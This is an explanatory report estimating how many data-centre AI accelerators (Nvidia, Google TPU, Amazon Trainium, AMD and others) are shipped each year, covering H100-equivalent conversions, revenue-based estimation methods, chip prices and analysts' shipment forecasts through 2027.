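# How many data-centre AI accelerators are shipped each year, and how fast one buyer could assemble a large cluster

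## What is being counted, and the steps from a chip order to a working cluster

A data-centre AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. AI companies install them by the thousand in data centres to train AI models and run them for users. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps open datasets on AI hardware.

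That total is an estimate, because chip companies rarely disclose unit sales. Analysts infer it from revenue, factory output, contracts and the data centres themselves. The total matters because the stock of accelerators limits how much AI research, training and everyday use the world can support. It also affects how quickly a single company, even one that starts with nothing, could acquire a very large number of them.

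### Who designs and makes accelerators

Most companies that design accelerators rely on other companies to make them. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Rival accelerator designers therefore compete for the same factory capacity. The main exception is Huawei, which turned to a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

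Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which any customer may buy if export law allows it. Google and Amazon design custom chips mainly for their own data centres, and outsiders have usually had to rent time on them. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the architecture of its chip, the TPU, while Broadcom handles the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Amazon does more of the work in-house, through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it acquired. Anthropic, the AI developer behind the Claude models, planned to buy a large number of TPUs outright in 2026, so the distinction between merchant and custom chips is becoming less clear.

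### Dies and packages

A die is one rectangle of silicon. A package is the finished accelerator, which may hold two or more dies along with the memory. Counting dies instead of packages can double a headline figure.

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Washington that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip* (Sun, 2025) reports the number as he gave it. Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell package normally contains two, so Epoch AI reads the statement as 3 million packages. That is much closer to its own revenue-based estimate of about 2.5 million.

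Huang had introduced the new way of counting that March. *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), predicted that it would be "a constant point of clarification". Nvidia planned to name its next-generation Rubin rack NVL144, after the 144 dies in its 72 packages. A year later Nvidia was calling its Rubin racks NVL72, according to AI Central's *The Full Stack*. TrendForce (2025) also reports two large dies in each Rubin GPU, so readers will have to keep checking whether Nvidia is counting dies or packages. The package is generally the more useful unit, because it is what a buyer installs, powers and connects.

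### H100-equivalents

Packages still differ a great deal in strength. To add them up, analysts convert each type into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI uses this formula:

H100e = number of packages × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ those of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. Developers now widely use 8-bit formats both to train and to run models, and a chip's speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits halves. "Dense" means that the chip performs every operation. Nvidia's headline figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the quoted speed. Patel and colleagues say no one uses it. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure therefore introduces a twofold error.

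The Blackwell chips illustrate this conversion. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200, the standard Blackwell chip, at 9,000 trillion dense operations per second in a 4-bit format, which implies about 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. An H100 performs 989 trillion at 16 bits, which implies about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Most Blackwells go into rack systems called GB200 or GB300, where the rated speed per chip is 10% higher, so each Blackwell in a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

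| Accelerator | Designer | H100e per package | Packages for 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | Nvidia | about 2.5 | 400,000 |
| TPUv7 | Google | about 2.3 | 430,000 |
| H100 or H200 | Nvidia | 1 | 1 million |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 0.8 | 1.3 million |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | about two thirds | 1.5 million |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon (China) | about 0.26 | 3.8 million |

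In February 2026 Amazon reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, nearly half as many as Nvidia's 3 million Blackwells. In H100 equivalents (H100e), which measure computing power, Amazon's chips come to roughly 0.9 million and Nvidia's to 7.5 million, a ratio of about one to eight. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million chips had shipped worldwide by the end of 2025, with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100e. These two totals are easy to confuse, and they match only because many chips weaker than an H100 offset the stronger ones.

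H100e measure theoretical computing speed and leave out memory and the speed at which accelerators exchange data. The H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same logic die, as IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) points out, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80 and can read it over 40% faster. Both count as one H100e, even though the H200 is better at running large models, which is often limited by memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* announced an index that adds memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power alone grew 2.6-fold.

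The choice of number format can matter just as much. Blackwell chips have a fast 4-bit mode that the H100 lacks, so a buyer who can use it gets about 5 H100e from each GB200 chip instead of 2.5. IFP estimated America's advantage over China in computing power produced in 2026, assuming no chip exports or smuggling, at 21 to 1 with 8-bit figures for Blackwell and 49 to 1 with 4-bit figures. Definitions have also changed, and Epoch AI has published ownership estimates that used 16-bit speeds. H100e are good enough for adding up fleets but are a poor guide to which chip suits a particular job.

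### From wafer to working cluster

An accelerator begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A factory builds up circuits on the wafer layer by layer, in hundreds of steps (Grunewald and Phenicie, *How AI Chips Are Made*). Workers at a packaging plant then cut the wafer into dies and test them. In TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, the dies that pass go onto a shared base next to stacks of memory. Packaging can't start until the memory arrives, so a shortage of either memory or packaging lines will hold up finished dies. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks from completed wafer to sale, with packaging starting about eight weeks before the sale.

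The package then goes onto a circuit board and into a server or rack. In the most common Blackwell system, the GB200 NVL72, one rack holds 72 Blackwell packages, 36 ordinary processors and the equipment that links them. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the others. Parts may travel a long way. For some of Nvidia's American production, TrendForce cites chips from TSMC's plant in Arizona, servers from Texas and networking equipment from California.

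The next step is delivery. Nvidia and other sellers record revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, but Epoch AI notes that this customer may be a server assembler, which still has to build the machine and send it on. Installation can then take weeks or months, as technicians connect the racks to the network, the cooling system and the power supply. Epoch AI also mentions that buyers cancelled or delayed some early orders for the GB200, then a new design, because the racks had heating problems.

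The site also needs enough electricity. A current accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use power. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators need about 200 megawatts and a million need about 2 gigawatts. If the chips arrive before the power is available, the buyer can only store them.

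Finally, engineers have to find faulty parts and get their software to run reliably across thousands of chips. It is hard to tell from outside how long this takes. The newest chips probably begin earning revenue in less than a year, though Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, suggests they take that long. He points out that Microsoft had its first GB200 racks running in October 2024, whereas OpenAI released the first model partly trained on such racks in December 2025 and the first fully trained on them in February 2026. But the October date marks the first racks rather than a full cluster, the release dates include months of training, and a cloud company can rent out racks to run existing models in the meantime. The gap is better evidence of how long a new generation of chips takes to produce a new model than of how long the chips take to get running.

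### Made, shipped, owned and running

Depending on where in this chain an analyst counts, the same accelerators produce four different numbers.

The count of chips made includes those still in the seller's stock. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, of which $8.8 billion was finished goods. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once exports were approved. An estimate based on factory output would include those chips, but one based on revenue would miss them.

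Shipped chips have left the seller, though some may still be with a server maker. Owned chips have reached a final customer. Cumulative shipments slightly overstate the number owned, since Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. Running chips are installed, powered and usable. Companies often blur these categories. Amazon said that its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that they were running or only that they had arrived. Epoch AI leans towards the first reading, because Amazon added that customers had taken up all the capacity.

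These lags matter because the industry is growing quickly. The computing power it ships each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, if every chip took exactly one quarter to go from shipment to use, about a fifth of all the computing power ever shipped would not yet be running. Real lags vary, but the total shipped can be well above what is available at the time.

### Fleets, clusters and rented computing power

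A company's fleet is all of its accelerators, wherever they are. A cluster is a group of accelerators joined by a fast network, normally on one site, so that they can work on a single job. For example, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. The project had about a million accelerators in total, but it would be misleading to call it a million-accelerator cluster because they were split between two sites. A cluster will usually take longer to assemble than a fleet because it needs all of its power, cooling and networking in one place, while a fleet can grow wherever a company finds a building with spare power.

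Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Other companies use much of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at that point and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both owned very little of the hardware. Microsoft also rents some capacity from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in AI computing, and rents it out again to its own customers. A careless count could therefore credit the same chips to three companies. Epoch AI avoids this by assigning rented chips to the cloud company.

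Renting can be fast. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from roughly 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023. But cloud companies had to order those accelerators and find sites for them, so they did part of the waiting. A buyer that wants to own its accelerators has to complete every step itself, and it joins a queue that includes some very large customers. Nvidia's five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, according to the company's disclosures in Epoch AI's ownership data. How fast one buyer can assemble a large cluster therefore depends on what share of yearly shipments it can obtain and how soon it can get those accelerators running.

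## Evidence from sellers' revenue and disclosures

Listed companies must publish their revenue every quarter, even if they don't disclose unit sales. An analyst can estimate how many accelerators a company shipped by dividing its accelerator revenue by the approximate price of each one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies this approach to Nvidia, AMD, Google and the Chinese designer Cambricon. The Nvidia estimate is the most detailed, and it matters most because Nvidia sells the most AI chips.

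### How the Nvidia model works

Nvidia also sells gaming and car chips, so the model starts from its data-centre revenue. Nvidia splits this revenue into compute, which includes the accelerators, and networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch AI uses only the compute revenue.

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 to Jan 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
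| Feb 2023 to Jan 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| Feb 2024 to Jan 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| Feb to Oct 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

Compute revenue still includes some software and cloud rental. These brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of the total.

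The next step is to divide the hardware revenue among chip generations. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives give many hints when they present results. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. One quarter later, it made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. By October, the upgraded B300 accounted for two thirds of Blackwell sales. Epoch AI groups similar chips such as the H100 and H200 (the Hopper generation) and ignores minor products such as the L40.

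Crediting too much revenue to Hopper overstates the number of chips and understates their total computing power, while crediting too much to Blackwell does the reverse. At Epoch AI's average prices, $1 billion buys about 39,000 Hoppers or 27,000 Blackwells, but the Blackwells provide about 67,000 H100e of computing power.

Epoch AI then divides each generation's revenue by its average price, using a range of prices because nobody outside Nvidia knows the exact figure. If Nvidia earned $20 billion from GB200s in a quarter at an average price between $33,000 and $42,000, the number of chips would be between about 480,000 and 610,000. The revenue split is uncertain too, so Epoch AI uses a computer to pick a random value for every uncertain input, calculate the result and repeat this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval. According to Epoch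 AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of these intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median.

Epoch AI converts Nvidia's financial quarters, which end in January, April, July and October, into calendar quarters by assuming that sales run at a constant rate within each quarter. Because sales have usually been growing, this dates some chips slightly too early or too late, but it barely affects yearly totals.

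### What an accelerator sells for

Price is the hardest input to estimate. The model needs Nvidia's compute revenue per accelerator shipped, but published prices may refer to a bare chip, a chip's share of a complete server, or a chip's share of a rack with all its networking. Nvidia's compute revenue per accelerator is higher than the price of a bare chip, because Nvidia sells some complete servers, and lower than a chip's share of the rack price, because other companies supply some of the parts and Nvidia records revenue from its own networking equipment separately.

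Epoch AI bases its GB200 price estimate on the price of a 72-chip rack. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. After allowing for networking and parts from other suppliers, Epoch AI arrives at $35,000 to $40,000 per chip. It then widens the range to $33,000 to $42,000 because the first one looked too narrow, an adjustment it calls "somewhat unprincipled". For the GB300 it adds 10% to 20%, mostly because each chip has about 100 gigabytes more memory.

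| Accelerator | Price or cost per package | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 (2025) | $22,000 to $30,000 | $22,000 to $30,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | $33,000 to $42,000 | $13,000 to $17,000 |
| TPUv7, price to Google | $9,800 to $14,700 | $4,300 to $6,400 |
| Trainium2, cost to Amazon | about $4,000 | about $6,000 |

Google and Amazon appear to get computing power for less than half of what Nvidia's customers pay. Much of the gap is Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs only about $6,400 to make. However, the figures for Google's and Amazon's custom chips exclude networking and what the two companies spend on their own design teams. An outside buyer could not expect to pay those prices.

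Prices also depend on the customer. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the largest cloud companies paid about $190,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server, or under $24,000 per GPU including the rest of the server. Epoch AI collected public listings with prices around $35,000 per GPU. Apple, which buys few AI servers compared with hyperscalers, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per GB300 rack, while HSBC estimated the typical price at $3 million. These figures come from different sources and dates, but they suggest that a newcomer would pay noticeably more than the average.

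### Testing the model against Nvidia's totals

In late 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, excluding China. The average price follows directly:

$100 billion ÷ 4 million = $25,000

Both inputs are round numbers, though, and they don't quite match Epoch AI's own estimate of Hopper compute revenue, which totals about $126 billion. At $25,000 per chip, that revenue would mean 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000, it would mean 4.2 million. Epoch AI therefore suspects that the true average price was closer to $30,000, at least if the price includes server parts. L40 sales, which are counted as Hopper revenue in the model, may explain a little of the gap, but one analyst expected only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 revenue in 2023.

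Huang's disclosure also makes it possible to test the unit counts:

| Shipped through October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million |

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices in response to the same Nvidia figure used to test them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a code error that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Correcting the error pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the team raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been.

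Blackwell is a better test, and the model's count was about 15% too low. One possible reason is price. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimates of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s by its average prices gives about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue. Dividing that by Nvidia's 3 million chips gives around $33,000 each, the very bottom of the GB200 price range. Epoch AI notes that some customers bought cheaper versions outside the large racks, and that its prices may be a little high. It may also have attributed some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would help explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count is low. The 15% error is still small compared with the model's usual uncertainty interval, and the model's total for the two generations is 6.8 million, compared with Nvidia's 7 million.

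### An estimate for 2026

The same method gives a rough count for more recent quarters. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Nearly $20 billion came from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in its first quarter of volume shipments, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware).

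The split between compute and networking has to be assumed. Nvidia's "Compute & Networking" segment took in $106 billion that quarter, but this figure combines the two. The assumption here is based on the same quarter of 2025, when Nvidia (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* puts compute at $43.03 billion of that and networking at $8.19 billion, so compute's share was 84%. Networking had grown 162% in a year and compute 56%, which implies that compute's share had been about 90% the year before. If the share kept falling, but more slowly, it would have been about 80% by October 2026.

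We also assume that accelerators make up 95% of compute revenue, since Nvidia now sells more stand-alone processors alongside its software and cloud services, and that Rubin revenue includes the same proportion of networking and other items as the rest of the revenue. We treat everything other than Rubin as Blackwell, at about $40,000 per chip. Our Rubin price of $55,000 is a guess, somewhat more than a quarter above Epoch AI's average for the GB300.

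| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Low count | Central | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share of data-centre revenue | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Revenue from accelerators | $77 billion | $82 billion | $87 billion |
| Price per Blackwell | $49,000 | $40,000 | $33,000 |
| Price per Rubin | $75,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| Packages shipped | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 2.5 million |

In the central case, Nvidia shipped about 1.7 million Blackwells and nearly 300,000 Rubins. The Blackwell price affects the total far more than the Rubin price because Rubin was still a small part of sales. Even if each Rubin is counted as only one Blackwell, the quarter's shipments would equal almost 5 million H100e, about a quarter of all the AI computing power the industry had shipped by the end of 2025.

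There is some reason to trust the older Blackwell prices for this period. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia was absorbing higher component costs to honour orders at the prices already agreed. Nvidia planned new prices for its next financial year, which starts in early 2027. Estimates beyond that point will need a higher price per chip, or they will count price rises as extra accelerators.

Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in July, 18% more than in the previous quarter, which implies about $75 billion for that earlier quarter. Adding the October quarter brings the nine-month total to $272 billion, just over twice the $131.4 billion for the same months in 2025. Under the central assumptions, this revenue corresponds to about 5 million accelerators.

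Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the final quarter of the financial year ending January 2027. If data centres again account for 93% of that revenue, the company will ship roughly 7 million accelerators over the year. The low and high assumptions give about 5.5 million and 9 million. These totals exclude other companies' accelerators.

### Amazon's correction

Amazon does not sell Trainium chips or publish what it spends on them, so there is little data for the revenue method. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate instead starts from the roughly one million Trainium2 chips at the two Project Rainier sites, a count based on satellite images and company statements.

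To estimate Amazon's whole fleet from those sites, Epoch AI assumed that Project Rainier held 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Its first published estimate was 2.5 million chips. A later version of the calculation gave 1.9 million, with an interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

On 5 February Amazon disclosed a fleet of 1.4 million. In March Epoch AI adopted that figure in place of its own estimate, which had been about 1.8 times as high.

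The count of a million chips at the two sites may well have been right. Those chips would make up almost three quarters of a fleet of 1.4 million. Multiplying Epoch AI's two assumed ranges gives a share between 42% and 77%, so the true share was probably near the top of that range. Data centres that outsiders can observe give a fairly solid minimum for a company's total, but the total also depends on what the company has installed elsewhere, which outsiders know much less about.

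Amazon's statement describes its fleet in early February rather than at the end of December. Epoch AI allows an error of about 10% for the difference in dates and for the vague word "landed". The statement also covers only Trainium2. Amazon may have produced 200,000 to 1 million older chips in 2024, though each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 because too little information was available, so its total for Amazon may be too low.

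### Google and AMD

Google does not say how many TPUs it has, but its spending on them can be estimated from the AI chip revenue that its supplier, Broadcom, publishes. For 2025, that revenue was $20 billion. Broadcom's managers indicated that about 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips. Analysts attribute around 90% of the $13 billion to Google, which suggests that it spent about $12 billion on TPUs.

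Epoch AI then has to work out the price, because Google doesn't publish that either. It adds up what a TPU costs to make: the logic die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and the circuit board with its power supply, assembly and testing. To this it adds Broadcom's profit, using the formula:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Gross margin is the share of the price left after manufacturing costs. Epoch AI's best guess for Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is 60%, within a range of 50% to 65%. For a TPU that costs $5,000 to make, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin gives about $14,300. With $12 billion to spend, Google could have bought 1.2 million TPUs at the lower price or about 840,000 at the higher one. The evidence on the margin conflicts. The bank UBS estimated it at 55%. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion that it was 45%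 to 50% and said it would be similar to the margin on the company's other chips.

The mix of TPU versions matters even more. Epoch AI's median price is $4,100 for the TPUv6e, a cheaper chip designed mainly to run models, and $12,000 for the more powerful TPUv7. The same $12 billion would buy 2.9 million TPUv6e chips or 1 million TPUv7 chips. Google was buying several versions in 2025, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate the proportions. In January 2026 it revised its assumptions about the mix and about Broadcom's margins, mainly because it now believed that production moved faster from one version to the next. Epoch AI reports that the revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their combined computing power by 36%.

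These TPU estimates are weaker than those for Nvidia. Nvidia reports its own compute revenue, whereas Epoch AI has to infer Google's spending from a supplier that also serves other customers. There is also no official TPU count to check the result against, as there was for Blackwell. Some outside estimates agree with Epoch AI's prices, but one research firm put the TPUv7 at $8,000, a third below Epoch AI's median. If that firm is right, each dollar spent on the TPUv7 bought 50% more chips than Epoch AI estimates.

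AMD reports revenue from accelerators and ordinary server processors together, but it said that accelerators earned more than $5 billion in 2024. Its main accelerator that year, the MI300X, sold for about $10,000 to $15,000, and Microsoft reportedly paid around $10,000. At those prices, $5 billion corresponds to roughly 330,000 to 500,000 chips. AMD gave no accelerator figure for the third quarter of 2025, so Epoch AI guessed that accelerators made up between a third and a half of its $4.3 billion of data-centre revenue. AMD sells few enough accelerators that even a large error would barely change the estimated world total.

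### The world total and its growth

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world had over 15 million H100e of AI computing power and that the total was growing 3.3-fold a year. Its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, of which companies sold more than 10 million during that year. In Epoch AI's revisions early in 2026, new assumptions about TPUs raised the total, while a correction to the Trainium2 figures removed about 700,000 H100e.

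Epoch AI gives the 20 million as a round number without an interval. Its typical range for a single chip in a single quarter, a factor of 1.5 either way, would put the total between about 13 million and 30 million. The total should be less uncertain than that, because some errors cancel out when many estimates are added together, and because more than half of it consists of Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells, for which Nvidia has disclosed unit sales. The figure leaves out several designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel, whose chips Epoch AI believes make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta says that it has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

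The growth rate is uncertain because the sales figure for 2025 is given only as "more than 10 million" H100e. The total would have only doubled that year if companies sold slightly more than 10 million, but grown 3.3-fold if they sold about 14 million. The lower rate of 2.6-fold that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 may reflect a real slowdown, better data or both.

At 2.6-fold growth, the total would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, an increase of 32 million. Nvidia's estimated 7 million accelerators would contribute about 18 million if each were worth 2.5 H100e, and more once Rubin's extra speed is included. Google, Amazon and the others would have to supply most of the rest. That seems plausible given how fast their programmes have been growing, but it is a large amount, and their output is the hardest to estimate.

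### What revenue leaves out

Many accelerators go to server makers first, so revenue is often not enough to identify their final owners. Nvidia reports sales to hyperscalers as a group but not to each one. Those sales came to $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in the October 2026 quarter. Custom chips were easier to trace while Google and Amazon kept what they ordered, but TPU sales to Anthropic will make it harder to determine who owns Google's chips and what their average price is.

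Revenue also excludes unsold stock. Nvidia reported that its inventory rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July. Some of this was components and unfinished products, but the increase suggests that production exceeded sales.

New kinds of contract could make revenue a less reliable guide to shipments. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds under which it sells them hardware and also receives part of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. If Nvidia recorded that income as compute revenue, dividing total compute revenue by the price of a chip would overestimate the number of accelerators shipped.

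Revenue also doesn't show when a chip starts working. Nvidia says that its hyperscale customers got Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time the previous generation took. These are the seller's figures, and they cover some of the world's most experienced buyers, whose data centres were ready to receive the racks. A company without a finished site could take far longer, but Nvidia would report the same revenue.

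## Evidence from analysts' unit counts and forecasts

Market-research firms and banks count accelerators directly, so their figures don't depend on a guess about prices. They also produce most of the public forecasts for 2027 and 2028. But they disclose little about their methods, and the same firm sometimes publishes two totals that don't match.

### How analysts count accelerators

Analysts gather much of their evidence in Taiwan, home to TSMC and several of the largest server makers. They ask component suppliers about orders, estimate how much of TSMC's packaging capacity each chip designer has reserved, and ask server makers how many machines they expect to build.

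Analysts can estimate chip shipments by multiplying the number of packaging wafers reserved by the number of finished packages per wafer. *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026) reports that the Japanese bank Nomura had expected AMD's AI chips to receive 135,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity. If each wafer yielded ten finished packages, AMD could ship 1.35 million accelerators. At fifteen per wafer, it could ship about 2 million. These yields are illustrative, but an analyst has to assume one, and the estimate is 50% higher at fifteen than at ten.

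Analysts can compare counts from different points in the supply chain. Counterpoint Research's *AI ASICs Shipment Forecast, Dec 2025* (2025) breaks down custom chips, which the industry calls ASICs, by customer, design company, wafer source and packaging. 鉅亨網's *Bernstein逆勢看多AI！上調伺服器、AI晶片出貨預測、稱2026年是ASIC轉折年* describes how the brokerage Bernstein went beyond interviews and checked its 2026 forecasts against Taiwanese suppliers' expected revenue and Taiwan's exports to the United States. Exports in the category that includes AI servers rose 63% in one quarter, which supports the claim that shipments were rising fast. However, the category also includes ordinary servers, and higher prices raise export values too.

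Outsiders can't reproduce most of these estimates because the suppliers are usually anonymous, the firms sell the full data to subscribers, and the press reports only a few headline numbers. Several firms may also be talking to the same suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Banks also have an interest in the results. Goldman Sachs published its server forecast together with "buy" recommendations for 17 Taiwanese companies, most of them suppliers to the industry, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *外資力挺AI狂潮！2028年美系CSP砸逾兆元 17台廠賺翻*.

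### Annual shipments by vendor

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with its own research arm, has the most complete public series. It counts "high-end" accelerators, broadly those with high-bandwidth memory. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts 25.95 million units for 2027, up 64.5%. The total for 2026 follows from the growth rate:

25.95 million ÷ 1.645 = 15.8 million

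The same division gives 2026 figures of 7.7 million for Nvidia and 3.4 million for Google. 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU* also gives a 2027 forecast of 2.55 million for Amazon, up 71.9%, which implies about 1.5 million in 2026.

聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* reports that DIGITIMES revised the forecast on 1 December 2026, cutting Nvidia's 2027 figure by 500,000 units and raising Amazon's to more than 3 million. DIGITIMES attributed the Nvidia cut to new US export rules and Google's growing use of its own chips. The two changes nearly cancel out. The table uses the revised numbers for 2027.

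| Year | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | Others | Total | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.5 million, including other GPU makers | not public | not public | not public | under 2.6 million | Estimate, calculated from growth rates |
| 2024 | 3.6 million | 2.5 million | in "Others" | 1.6 million | 7.7 million | Forecast made in 2024 |
| 2025 | 5.2 million Blackwells (JP Morgan) | not public | not public | not public | over 10 million | Forecasts made in 2025 |
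| 2026 | 7.7 million | 3.4 million | 1.5 million | 3.2 million | 15.8 million | Estimate made before the year ended |
| 2027 | 8.6 million | over 8 million | over 3 million | about 6 million | 26 million | Forecast |

DIGITIMES appears to count packages rather than dies in all its figures. If it were counting dies, Nvidia would have shipped fewer than 4 million accelerators in 2026, little more than half of what its revenue implies. "Others" includes AMD, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese designers, and Huawei alone accounts for 2.1 million in 2027.

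The evidence for the early rows is weaker than for the later ones. For 2024, DIGITIMES gave Nvidia 46.7% of 7.67 million accelerators, or 3.6 million. According to FTC Electronics, a separate DIGITIMES report from the same month gave it 92.5% of 4.82 million high-end server GPUs, or 4.5 million. Nvidia's compute revenue that year was $102.3 billion, which is about $29,000 per chip on the lower count and $23,000 on the higher one. Both are plausible prices for a Hopper, so revenue doesn't show which count is right. The GPU figure for 2023 is the 4.82 million divided by the 217% growth forecast in DIGITIMES's *Cloud GPU growth to stabilize in 2025 after rapid increase*.

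### How far the figures for 2026 agree

Estimates of Nvidia's 2026 shipments are fairly close. Bernstein expects 6.7 million and DIGITIMES 7.7 million. The Taiwanese brokerage Fubon expects 8.2 million, according to TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026). The revenue method gives about 7 million for the year ending one month later.

Part of the gap comes from timing. Bernstein counts chips when customers deploy them, while Fubon counts them when Nvidia supplies them, so Fubon's number will be larger in a growing market. Bernstein's figure follows from its forecast of 61,000 NVL72 racks, which hold 4.4 million GPUs. Bernstein expects those racks to take about 65% of the total, which gives nearly 6.8 million.

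The rack forecasts agree less well. The last row comes from unnamed institutional analysts cited in 聯合新聞網's *AI 伺服器 2027需求續強 法人估全球出貨量年增24%*.

| Forecaster | Made in | Racks in 2026 | Racks in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (includes AMD) | June 2026 | 55,000 | 105,000 |
| Bernstein | August 2026 | 61,000 | 88,000 |
| Nomura | November 2026 | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Unnamed analysts | November 2026 | 80,000 | 101,000 |

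With the year almost over, estimates from two sets of analysts still differed by 20,000 racks, or 1.4 million GPUs. This may be because some count a rack when its parts leave one factory, while others count it when the finished rack leaves the next.

Nomura's forecast for Nvidia's Rubin accelerator shows how much a total depends on the point at which units are counted. The bank cut its 2026 estimate from 2.02 million Rubins to 1.63 million. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) attributes the cut to poor yields of HBM4 (the newest high-bandwidth memory), tight packaging capacity and the extra cooling that Rubin racks need. Yet Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold only about 300,000 Rubins in the quarter to October, the first with volume shipments. To reach 1.63 million by the end of December, it would have to sell about 650,000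 Rubins a month, as many as it has recently sold per month of all accelerators combined.

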